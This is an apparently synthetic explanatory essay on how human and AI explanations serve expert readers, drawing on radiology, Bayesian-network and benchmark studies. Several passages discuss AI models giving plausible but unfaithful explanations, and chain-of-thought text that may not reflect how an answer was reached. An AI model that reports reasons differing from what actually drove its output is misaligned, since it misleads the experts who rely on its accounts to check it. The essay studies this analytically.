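# Human and Machine Explanations Compared: How Well Each Serves an Expert's Understanding

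## What is being compared: explainers, expert readers and understanding

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who rely on them. Most current systems are neural networks, which learn from examples and store what they learn as millions or billions of numbers. Nobody, including the engineers, can tell why a system produced a particular output just by looking at those numbers. People have a similar problem with each other. Doctors, judges and mathematicians rely on other people's judgements, and when they ask for reasons, the reasons they get are sometimes poor. Researchers now compare what a knowledgeable reader gets from another person's explanation with what the same reader gets from a machine's.

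Suppose a radiologist is reading a chest CT scan that shows a nodule (a small round spot) in one lung. A colleague thinks it looks malignant, and she asks him why. He answers that the edge is spiculated, meaning that fine spikes run out from it, and that such spikes often form where a tumour is growing into surrounding tissue. She then runs the scan through an AI system, which returns a high malignancy score, a coloured overlay on the image and a sentence that also mentions spiculation.

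The colleague's answer contains two kinds of explanation. His statement that he called the nodule malignant because of its spikes is an explanation of a decision, which gives the reasons a person or system reached a particular judgement. His statement that spikes form where a tumour invades tissue is an explanation of a subject, which describes why something is true or how it works. It would hold even if he had never seen the scan. He could be right about how spikes form but wrong about why he made his judgement, perhaps because the nodule's size settled it before he noticed the edge. She can use a pathology textbook to check what he said about tumours, but not what he said about his own judgement.

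It also matters whether the explainer is explaining its own judgement or someone else's. The colleague was explaining his own. A trainee who had read only his report and told her that he must have gone by the spikes would be inferring the reasons for someone else's. Machine explanations can be of either kind. A language model can write an explanation of its own answer, while the software that draws a coloured overlay works on a model from outside. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that language models have an advantage in explaining their own answers, on the grounds that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate access to how that answer came about.

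### The forms an explanation takes

The coloured overlay is an attribution map, which marks the parts of an image or text that most influenced a model's output. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) presents a chest X-ray model that produces its map directly from its scores. The model cuts the image into 64 squares, scores each one separately for a condition such as fluid around the lung, and averages the scores. The map colours each square by its score, with red for evidence in favour of the condition and blue for evidence against. More common methods, such as Grad-CAM, estimate which regions mattered from a finished network's internal signals, and the estimate can be inaccurate. People make maps too, by pointing, drawing or looking. *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of five radiologists over the same 41 chest X-rays and found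 that their gaze rested longest on the lungs and heart. A gaze map can also mislead, since a person can look hard at something and then dismiss it.

A written rationale, such as the colleague's remark about spikes, states the reasons for an answer in ordinary language. *Visual question answering-based image-finding generation for pulmonary nodules on chest CT* (2026) describes a machine counterpart, a system that takes an image of a nodule and a question about it, such as whether the nodule is spiculated or how clear its margin is, and writes the answer. Asked for a general description, it produces the kind of sentence a radiologist would put in a report. That sentence describes the nodule but doesn't show whether any of the features it mentions led to a verdict of malignancy.

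Language models also write intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before or with an answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that this text is a transcript of thinking. The study tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on sentences like "more people have been to Paris than I have", which sound fine but mean nothing. The model's chains grew longer on such sentences, much as people slow down over them. But its chains for ordinary control sentences often ran to about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is strangely long for such simple input.

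The human counterpart is thinking aloud. In *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice*, Yoon, Boutis and colleagues (2020) had four physicians with radiology training and seven medical students talk while they diagnosed X-rays of children's elbows. In 43 per cent of their cases, the physicians named the key finding at once, without reporting any steps a listener could follow, compared with 18 per cent for the students. But the physicians also described more deliberate searching and cited more rules than the students did.

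Human and machine reasoning also look different when they go wrong. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared about 192,000 reasoning records from 18 models with 1,346 records of lay people thinking aloud. When people went wrong, their reasoning tended to become incoherent and they commented more on their own uncertainty and limits, whereas the models' reasoning stayed coherent even when it was wrong. This makes it harder for a reader to catch a machine's mistake from the way the explanation is told.

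One kind of explanation describes what the parts inside a model do. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious work of this kind, tries to reverse-engineer the computations of a trained network. It is simpler to build the model from parts that already have names. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (Tushar, Adamo and Rubin, 2026) does this for lung nodules. A large pretrained image model turns the scan into a long list of numbers, and eight small regressions turn that list into scores for eight features that radiologists use, including spiculation, texture and lobulation (a lobed outline). The last step adds up the weighted scores and the nodule's weighted size to predict malignancy. Because this step is only addition, a reader can see what each feature contributed, or change one score and see how the prediction changes. Psychologists of radiology have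 made similar diagrams of how people read images. Yoon and colleagues start from Harold Kundel's account, in which a radiologist takes in the image as a whole, scans for features, decides whether each one is pathological, and resumes the scan until nothing relevant is left. Kundel based this account on eye-tracking and response times, so it is also a description from outside.

### Faithful and plausible

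Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which report what actually drove the decision, from plausible ones, which seem reasonable to the reader whether or not they are faithful. Most later work uses this distinction.

The lung-nodule model shows how much these can differ. Tushar and colleagues built two versions, on two different image models, and tested them on scans from a medical centre that had supplied no training data. The versions scored 0.72 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect separation of malignant from benign nodules. Nodule size alone scored 0.73. Moving the spiculation score from low to high, with everything else fixed, raised the predicted risk by only about three percentage points. So if our radiologist's AI system worked like this one and its sentence cited the spikes, she would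 agree with the sentence even though it left out most of what produced the score. The model's own breakdown is more accurate, since it lists size as the largest contribution. Despite its name, the spiculation score also captures little of what radiologists mean by spiculation, accounting for 17 per cent of the variation in their ratings of it in the better version and 8 per cent in the other.

Her colleague can fail in the same way. If he based his judgment on size but mentioned the spikes because radiologists usually cite them, his explanation was plausible but unfaithful, though he may not have been lying.

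An explanation can also be faithful to a model but seem absurd to an expert. Chest X-rays carry a small "L" or "R" to mark the side of the body, and hospitals print it differently. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave and colleagues (2020) swapped these markers between images from patients with and without COVID-19. The kind of marker more common among the infected patients raised the models' predicted odds of disease, and swapping markers had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. A map that highlighted the letter would be faithful. Any radiologist would find the letter an absurd reason to diagnose COVID-19, and noticing this would help her see that the model is relying on something other than the lungs.

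This makes agreement with experts an unreliable test. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a network that detects fractures purely by the letter on the film, and two methods for explaining it, one that highlights the letter and one that highlights bones at random. The random method would hit the fracture more often, even though only the first shows what the network uses. On real X-rays, they counted how often a map's most intense point fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined as diseased. The rate was 38 per cent for Grad-CAM, 49 per cent for their own maps and 81 per cent for a radiologist. The maps point to different places than a radiologist does, but these rates do not show whether the maps misrepresent the model or the model uses different evidence. With an enlarged heart, for instance, people tend to outline the whole organ, while the maps highlight informative parts of its edge.

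A reader cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted words to see whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be faithful on every input, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is and in which cases.

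### What an expert does with an explanation

An expert's understanding shows in what she can do after reading an explanation, though researchers have several formal measures of it that do not always agree. She should, for example, be able to predict the AI system's score for the next case. An unfaithful explanation directly harms this ability. If it leads the radiologist to believe that the system goes by spikes when it actually goes by size, she will wrongly expect a low score for a large, smooth nodule. There is some evidence that machine explanations can help with prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of their own answers made their behaviour easier to predict, and for the best models corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The predictors were other language models, though, so the result can't be applied to radiologists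 without further work.

She should also be able to spot an error, for example by seeing that one of the supposed spikes is a blood vessel passing behind the nodule. An explanation can improve decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions but learn nothing about how it works. The more common danger is that explanations mislead users. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

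She should also be able to apply the idea elsewhere, which mostly requires an explanation of the subject. In the elbow study, one such idea was that a line drawn along the radius, a forearm bone, should meet a particular part of the upper arm bone, and that a miss suggests a dislocation. By the study's estimate, the physicians were right in 83 per cent of cases when they invoked a rule like this and 63 per cent when they did not. The students rarely tried one, and they did slightly worse when they did (29 per cent) than when they did not (38 per cent). The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the view that a rule helps little if the person using it has not learned when it applies.

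People also explain themselves for reasons that have little to do with the listener's understanding. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justifying, persuading and assigning blame among the uses of human explanation. A colleague defending a diagnosis may be doing any of these.

### Experts as readers

Much of the evidence on explanations comes from lay readers, and experts probably read explanations differently. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of an explanation whose technical vocabulary may convince an outsider, while a doctor would notice that the reasoning is flawed.

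In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) varied how familiar the material was to the same people. They showed 96 English-speaking lay participants an AI system's readings of handwritten numerals. Half the numerals were the ordinary 0 to 9 and half came from Kannada, an Indian script the participants were not expected to know. For both scripts, the explanation of each reading was three similar examples from the system's training data. With the unfamiliar script, participants had more trouble telling right readings from wrong ones, took longer, and rated the helpfulness of the explanations differently.

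*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison. It uses 20 snippets of dialogue in which a user questions an AI system about a loan decision or a diabetes risk score. Each snippet had two replies, one filled in from a fixed template and one written by a language model from the same facts. Twenty annotators, nine experts and eleven lay people, rated the replies from 1 to 5. Both groups found the language model's replies more coherent, more plausible and more useful. Experts rated the template replies higher on factual accuracy, at 4.54 against 3.82 for the language model. Lay raters scored the language model slightly higher on accuracy, at 3.79 against 3.59, but that difference could be due to chance.

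The experts had reason to complain, because the language model had sometimes misread the direction of the bars in a chart when replying about which factors had counted most in the decision. Their accuracy ratings fell furthest on those replies, to 2.35 against 4.55 for the template. They saw no difference where the model only had to rephrase background text. But the study is small and its accuracy ratings are shaky, because agreement even among the three most consistent experts was barely above chance overall. Agreement was clearly better only for the replies about which factors counted, so the drop there is the most believable part of the result.

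The nine experts were also experts in AI, and claimed no knowledge of lending or diabetes. A radiologist who specializes in nodules may know nothing about neural networks, and the two kinds of expertise don't necessarily protect against the same mistakes. Knowing about AI can even make people more likely to trust an explanation too much. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed people with and without an AI background three robots making identical moves. One gave its reasons in words, one only announced each move, and one displayed the numbers it used to choose. Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have, and the people with an AI background were more inclined to do so.

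There are three competing views of how human and machine explanations compare. The first is that machines should meet the standard set by expert human explanation. The second is that people are no more transparent than machines, so demanding more openness from an algorithm than from a doctor is a double standard. The third is that machines can explain to experts as well as people do, or better. The views differ on whether an expert needs a faithful explanation or only a useful one, whether an explanation from a person or a model can identify what drove a decision at all, and which readers and tests should provide the evidence.

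## The view that expert human explanation is the standard to meet

On this view, a machine explains well to the extent that it explains as a good specialist would. Experts already know how to question and check a colleague's explanation, and they could do the same with a machine's if it came in the same form. Mathematicians are similarly attached to the exposition that a human author puts around a proof. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) gives the most developed account of how people explain, based on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller thinks most AI researchers rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and that they should start from this research instead.

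### How people explain

Suppose an ophthalmologist looks at a photograph of the back of a patient's eye and diagnoses glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. An AI system makes the same diagnosis and returns an attribution map that highlights the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. The patient's family doctor wants to know the reasons for the diagnosis.

According to Miller, people explain why one thing happened rather than another. He calls the alternative the foil, and the person asking often leaves it unsaid. If the family doctor means "why glaucoma rather than a healthy eye?", the ophthalmologist can answer that the cup, a pale hollow in the middle of the disc, is unusually large. If he means "why glaucoma rather than a disc that is naturally large?", that answer doesn't help, because large healthy discs tend to have large cups too. She would have to point to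 a place where the rim around the cup has worn thin. The map highlights the disc in both cases. When nobody names a foil, Miller suggests that a glaucoma system could compare the patient with a typical person without the disease.

People also select which causes to mention, usually citing one or two and favouring abnormal ones. Even a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash, used in a classic experiment, contains over 20 events and 30 causes. People say that the Challenger space shuttle exploded because of faulty seals, not because there was oxygen in the air, although the explosion needed both. The patient's age, eye pressure and family history may all have contributed to the ophthalmologist's diagnosis, but she would probably mention just the thinned rim. A map is also selective, but it highlights regions according to how much they influenced the output, whether or not they are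 relevant to the question.

People prefer causes to probabilities. Miller gives the example of a student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam, and who won't be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about the same. The ophthalmologist could say that most eyes like this one turn out to have glaucoma, but it would be better to say that nerve fibres have died and left the rim thin where they used to run. This explains the eye itself, whereas the map at best explains the system's decision.

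Finally, people fit their explanations to the listener. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, point out that this includes leaving things out, since explaining what a listener already knows can suggest that you doubt they know it. The ophthalmologist would say "inferior notch" to another ophthalmologist, but would explain to a family doctor what the rim is. The map shows both doctors the same thing, and neither can follow up with a question.

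Miller concludes that displaying the causes of an output doesn't explain it, because the reader still has to build the explanation herself. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to maps for a different reason. Knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't tell you how the network uses it. Her example is a photograph of a dog with two maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. Rudin expects this to happen often, because maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label, and she complains that readers don't notice because researchers usually show only the map for the correct label. In the glaucoma case, a map for "healthy" might well highlight the disc too, since that is where anyone would look to rule out the disease. The chest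 X-ray maps of Wienholt and colleagues partly address this by colouring evidence for and against a condition differently, but a red square still doesn't show which of the features inside it counted as evidence.

Rudin, though, wants models simple enough that a person can read the calculation directly, rather than machines that imitate experts. She also distrusts the common practice of explaining a complex model with a second, simpler one, because the second can match the first's predictions while using different features. For instance, a system that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history could get an "explanation" that cites race, because race correlates with both. Rudin agrees that maps fall short, but her standard is faithfulness to the model's calculation, which a machine could fail to meet even if it explained things just like the people Miller describes.

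### Experts explaining a network's inferences

Most of the research Miller surveys concerns ordinary people's everyday explanations. Tešić and Hahn, in *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks*, asked experts for explanations instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. The probabilities of each variable's values depend on the variables that point to it, so evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of others. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* that people have trouble understanding these networks, despite their reputation for transparency.

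Tešić (2020) gives the full details in *Explanation and argument*. Three researchers with 5 to 40 years' experience of such networks received four well-known examples, each with 4 to 18 variables. Three of the examples modelled a chest clinic, a car that won't start, and wet grass, and the fourth had only letters for variables. The experts answered up to 35 questions of the form "given this evidence, how does the probability of that change, and why?" They returned 83 answers, which a fourth expert then compared.

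The answers did more than list the variables responsible. In the wet-grass network, our grass and a nearby wall are both wet, and the question is whether it rained. One expert replied that the wet grass alone would raise the probability of rain from 20 to about 32 per cent, but that the wet wall points strongly to the sprinkler, which lowers the probability of rain to about 11 per cent. All three experts relied heavily on causes, especially the most probable one, and more so in the three networks about real things than in the one with letters. They also reasoned about situations that had not occurred, such as what the wall would be like if it had rained. These habits resemble those Miller describes, and the experts mostly agreed with each other.

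They tended to mention a variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects, and to leave out the rest of the network. This omission is sensible, because once you know the state of all those neighbours, nothing else in the network can change the variable's probability. If some of them are unknown, though, a more distant variable can still matter. Some answers also gave only the direction of a change, not its size.

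I would not put much weight on results from three people, and Tešić calls them preliminary. The experts already knew the networks and had probably explained them before, and nobody tested whether a reader understood their answers. They were also explaining a calculation they could check on screen, which a doctor explaining her own diagnosis can't do. Even so, one of the quoted answers gives a probability of 2 per cent where the calculation only works with 25 per cent, though this may be a typing error. Still, the study gives a sense of what software is missing. Tešić describes a program for intelligence analysts that writes out how each piece of evidence changes the probabilities in a network. He considers its explanations accurate but not necessarily good, because they don't concentrate on what people find hard.

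### Scoring explanations for expert alignment

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) turns the view into a benchmark that measures expert alignment, the degree to which an explanation uses the features and reasoning that specialists in the field use. It includes 100 cases from each of seven datasets in cosmology, psychology and medicine. For each dataset, an AI research tool drafted a list of criteria from the literature, and specialists (ten across all the datasets) removed, added and reworded items until they were satisfied. A language model (GPT-5-mini) then scores explanations against the criteria, so no specialist has to read each new one.

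In the sepsis dataset, a model receives the records from a patient's first two hours in an emergency department. It predicts whether the patient is at high risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 12 hours, and explains its prediction in a few sentences. The list's nine criteria include an age of 65 or over, at least two signs from a standard set for inflammation, raised blood lactate, low blood pressure, and an early order for antibiotics or blood cultures.

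The scorer splits the explanation into single claims and discards any that the records don't support or that don't help explain the prediction. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and judges whether each group matches its criterion completely (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). Each claim gets the highest score of any group it belongs to, discarded claims get 0, and the final score is the average over all claims. Suppose an explanation makes five claims: the patient is 72, has a fever, has a fast heartbeat, seems calm, and probably has sepsis. The age matches completely and gets 1. The fever and the fast heartbeat are together the two signs of inflammation, so each gets 1, although either alone would have been only a partial match. The last two claims get 0, so the explanation's final score is 3 out of 5, or 0.6.

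Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were available in January 2026. These are the lowest and highest average scores when the models simply had to explain their answers:

| Dataset | What the model judges | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | The emotion in an online comment | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Politeness | How polite a message is | 0.83 | 0.89 |
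| Mass maps | Two properties of the universe, from a map of matter | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Supernova | The type of an object in the sky, from its changing brightness | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Gallbladder surgery | Where it is safe to cut | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Cardiac arrest | Whether an arrest is imminent | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Sepsis | Whether the patient is at high risk | 0.36 | 0.56 |

Telling the models to reason step by step or to question themselves generally didn't help. More surprisingly, alignment had little to do with accuracy. On sepsis, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest alignment and got 59 per cent of cases right, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest and got 65 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. On supernovae, GPT-5-mini scored 0.89 for alignment but correctly identified only 19 per cent of the objects. It could evidently describe light curves the way an astronomer does without being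 able to interpret them. Havaldar and colleagues infer that high-performing models don't appear to rely on expert reasoning. I don't think the benchmark can show this, because it scores the explanation a model writes, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The scoring has its own weaknesses. The researchers, who are not clinicians, checked a sample by hand and judged 89 per cent of the alignment labels for sepsis to be right, but agreement between annotators was modest, at 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians accepted most labels but complained that the models mixed up risk factors with diagnostic criteria, and that real diagnosis is more flexible than a set of cut-offs. There is also no score for explanations written by clinicians, so it is hard to know whether 0.56 is poor or about what a busy doctor would get.

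### Whether the standard is the right one

Miller's account describes how people explain, but explanations of this kind may still be wrong or unclear. His own survey includes some evidence of this from experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in which people read about a patient with several symptoms and chose between one disease that explained them all and a combination of separate diseases. They tended to choose the single disease even when given figures showing that the combination was more probable, although the figures weakened the preference. A doctor with the same preference would give neat explanations that her listeners liked but that were wrong more often than necessary. Miller also accepts that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get someone to act in a good way, but an expert deciding whether to accept a diagnosis should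 not want one.

Selection also has a drawback. Miller reports a study in which people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness. Those given correct and complete explanations understood the system best, though they had to put in more effort. An expert may well think the effort worthwhile. Experiments such as those by Morrison and colleagues can test how much human strategies of explanation help readers.

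Defenders can reply that the form of an explanation is separate from its truth, so a machine can take the form from people and the content from its own workings. If asked why it diagnosed glaucoma rather than a large healthy disc, it could search for the smallest change to the image that would reverse its output, and report that. Miller treats truth as necessary for a good explanation, though he counts a fact as meeting this condition if the listener considers it likely. I find the reply convincing, but it concedes that human explanation sets a standard only for how to present reasons, and someone still has to test separately whether the reasons are faithful.

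Expert alignment also penalises a correct reason if specialists haven't noticed it yet. In one of the benchmark's own examples, a sepsis claim that the patient's platelet count had gone up got a low mark because the relevant criterion concerns low counts. If high counts turned out to be a useful warning in some patients, the claim would still get a low mark until somebody changed the list of criteria. Yet a model gets full marks for pointing out that antibiotics have been ordered, although the staff already know this.

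One reply is that specialists can revise the list, and that until they do, nobody should rely on an unfamiliar reason without evidence for it. A doctor in an emergency department has no way to check a sign that nobody has studied. Many unfamiliar reasons are also bad ones, like the letters on the X-ray films that the COVID-19 models picked up. Havaldar and colleagues present alignment as a separate quality from faithfulness and plausibility, so a low score needn't mean that a reason is false. Requiring evidence first seems right for routine care. It works less well in research, where part of the point of using a machine is to find something the experts have missed. A meaningless shortcut and a real discovery would both score close to zero, and it would take a study of the patients themselves to tell them apart.

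## The view that people are no more transparent than machines

Anyone who wants machines to explain themselves as experts do is assuming that experts can show how they reach their judgements. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think this assumption is too generous to people. They suspect that critics of AI apply a double standard of transparency. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

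1. Human deciders are opaque. They can give reasons, but the reasons don't reveal the mental processes behind a decision, and people are often mistaken about what moved them.
2. Society still accepts such reasons as enough to justify most decisions and to let others challenge them.
3. Algorithms can give reasons of the same kind.
4. The openness we demand should depend on what is at stake in a decision, whoever or whatever makes it.
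5. It is therefore a double standard to insist that algorithms also reveal their inner workings, and usually an unjustified one.

The evidence for human opacity comes mostly from law and psychology. Judges have to give reasons, but a judge may decide what outcome is fair first and then search for precedents to support it. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, so that part of the reasoning gets little scrutiny. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review which found that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors similarly, although most of them try to be impartial. Even a judge who states how much weight she gave each factor when sentencing doesn't reveal how she arrived at the weights. In experiments on introspection, people also misreport what influenced them. These findings show that much of human judgement is hidden, but they are weaker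 evidence that people and machines are equally opaque.

### Reasons instead of inner workings

Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to say what kind of reasons an algorithm could give. Dennett holds that we can explain what something does by describing its physics, its design, or its beliefs and goals. He calls the last approach the intentional stance, and people use it on each other all the time. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, her friends will be satisfied to hear that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. A description of her neurons would be much longer and wouldn't help them.

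An algorithm has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it does weigh factors, and Zerilli and colleagues think people most want to know how it weighs them. They give the example of a system that sets car insurance prices. It could list how much each factor raised or lowered a driver's predicted risk, such as night trips raising it and long experience lowering it. It could state what would have changed the result, for instance that she would have qualified for the lowest price if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night. It could also describe a similar past customer, or give the share of drivers in her age group who qualified for that price. Zerilli and colleagues most favour the list of factors and the statement of what would have changed the result. The list has roughly the structure of a judge's reasons, and the statement answers the kind of "why this rather than that?"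 question that Miller thinks people usually ask.

Explanations like these often come from the kind of second, simpler model that Rudin distrusts. Zerilli and colleagues are less worried, because they regard human reasons, too, as simplified models of what goes on in a brain.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they oppose rules that treat a system's inner workings as the ideal explanation. Their main example is a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent AI in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if it was less accurate. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human deciders in these fields can't meet such a standard either, and that the rule could keep better systems out of the fields where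 they would help most.

They would rather match the checks to the stakes. Parole decisions and medical screening would need both certification and regular performance reviews, whether a person or a machine makes the decisions. Certification alone might be enough for a system that ranks web pages. They answer the common objection that a single algorithm can rule on millions of people by saying that a supreme court does too, and that wide impact means higher stakes. They make an exception if AI becomes much more accurate and less biased than people. Regulators could then reasonably hold it to a stricter standard than any human meets, since those gains are the point of using it.

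Most of these examples involve people affected by a decision, such as a driver or a defendant. A doctor who consults an AI system, by contrast, has to decide whether to act on its output and will answer for the result. Draft guidance on the European Union's data protection law, which Zerilli and colleagues quote, makes a similar distinction. It says a complex mathematical explanation is generally irrelevant to the people affected, but recommends providing one where experts need it to verify how a decision process works.

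### How well people understand human deciders

In 2013 an American court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years of detention, partly because an algorithm rated him likely to reoffend. Loomis appealed because the algorithm was a trade secret and he couldn't find out how it had judged him. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), point out that judges assess defendants every day without explaining how, and that this seems to bother people less. They propose that people wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions.

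They tested this in three experiments with about 400 people each, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read about a judge estimating a prisoner's risk of reoffending, a recruiter assessing video interviews or a radiologist looking for osteoarthritis on MRI scans, or about an algorithm doing the same job. Half rated how well they understood the process, from 1 to 7, and then had to explain it. The other half explained it in detail before giving their rating, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know something. Psychologists use this method to expose an illusion of understanding, since people who understand a process shouldn't lose much confidence by writing it down.

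| Who or what decides | Average rating before explaining | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm for risk of reoffending | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm for interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm for MRI scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Explaining lowered the ratings for people by about two points and the ratings for algorithms by about one. The extra drop for people is statistically small because individuals differed a great deal. It accounts for 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in ratings once the experiment's other effects are set aside.

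Bonezzi and colleagues think the cause is projection. People imagine how they would make a decision and assume that another person does it the same way, but they are less inclined to assume this of an algorithm. In another experiment, 400 people read that ordinary people find it either easy or very difficult to judge the risk of reoffending. They then rated their understanding of a judge or an algorithm before and after explaining the process. Among those who read that it was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. Among those who read that it was difficult, ratings fell by 0.48 points for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that could be due to chance. People's confidence in their own method also correlated more strongly with their confidence about the judge (0.76) than with their confidence about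 the algorithm (0.48).

Another 400 people read about a radiologist or an algorithm, and some first had to write about how they differed from it. This exercise cut the drop for the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36 but did not clearly change the drop for the algorithm. That fits the projection account, since people project less onto those who seem unlike them.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar illusion in medicine in five experiments with 2,699 participants. People overestimated how well they understood medical decisions made by human providers. They also believed they understood these decisions better than those made by algorithms, which made them more reluctant to use algorithms. Brief interventions that made people feel they understood the algorithm made them more willing to use it.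 Such interventions also worked in a field study of Google ads for a skin cancer app, with a sample of 14,013. But a short explanation could easily make people more willing to use a system without helping them recognize when it is wrong.

These studies help explain why a double standard exists. They don't establish that human and algorithmic decisions are equally opaque, because they measured how well people felt they understood the decisions and didn't compare this with what the judge or algorithm actually did. The participants also weren't specialists, and Bonezzi and colleagues gave them no information about how the decider worked. A radiologist who imagines how a colleague reads a scan is projecting too, but she had much the same training, so her guess may well be right.

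### Predicting a person and predicting a machine

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people could actually predict the success of a human and a neural network. In the study, 119 students in Zurich played 30 practice rounds of a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of recorded landing attempts, 20 by a human player and 20 by a neural network, and guessed whether each would succeed. The researchers had chosen recordings in which the human and the network succeeded equally often. Some students knew which kind of player they were watching and others didn't.

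| | Network's landings predicted correctly | Human's landings predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, player known | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failures, player known | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successes, player not known | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failures, player not known | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The gap was about nine percentage points overall, and it hardly depended on whether students knew who was playing. Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to playing style. The human tended to steady the ship above the target and then descend, as most people do, while the network often came down outside the flags and slid the ship along the ground into place. Since 60 per cent of the landings succeeded, always guessing "success" would have predicted the network's results slightly better than the students did. The students thought they had predicted both players equally well. Those who were better at the game were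 more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

This result counts against the claim that people are as opaque as machines, at least if being transparent includes being predictable. It also complicates the projection story, because imagining yourself in the other player's place seems to work reasonably well when that player is human. However, the students saw only behaviour, not reasons, and they were novices who landed about one ship in ten on average. A network trained on human play might also have been easier to predict.

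### Design faults and features without names

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) accept in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that reasons are often enough, but describe two situations that justify a higher standard for algorithms.

In one of these, a system's design is at fault. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a broken sensor gave its stability software a wrong reading of the plane's angle and the software pushed the nose down. In terms of beliefs and goals, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That description is true, but anyone who wants to prevent the next crash also needs to know that the software was designed to rely heavily on a single sensor.

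Günther and Kasirzadeh consider the objection that people sometimes need explanations of this kind too. If someone with a neurological disorder swears involuntarily, we explain it by the disorder, not a wish to offend. They reply that we usually can't explain a human decision by the design of the brain, because we know too little about the brain, whereas we can often examine an algorithm. Engineers can also change an algorithm, which makes them responsible for its design in a way that nobody is responsible for a colleague's brain. They conclude that we should demand more of algorithms by default, though the drawbacks can outweigh the reasons for doing so.

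Zerilli and colleagues could accept most of this. They object to making inner workings the normal form of explanation, but an engineering investigation after a crash would fit within the performance reviews they recommend. Hospitals do something similar when they look past a surgeon's stated reasons and ask how long she had been awake. The aircraft is also an easy case, because engineers wrote the rules its software followed. A neural network is much harder to read, so in practice it is more like a brain than the Boeing software is. But engineers can run a network again on altered inputs or switch off parts of it, which they can't do to a colleague. This seems a good enough reason to demand more of a network when it fails.

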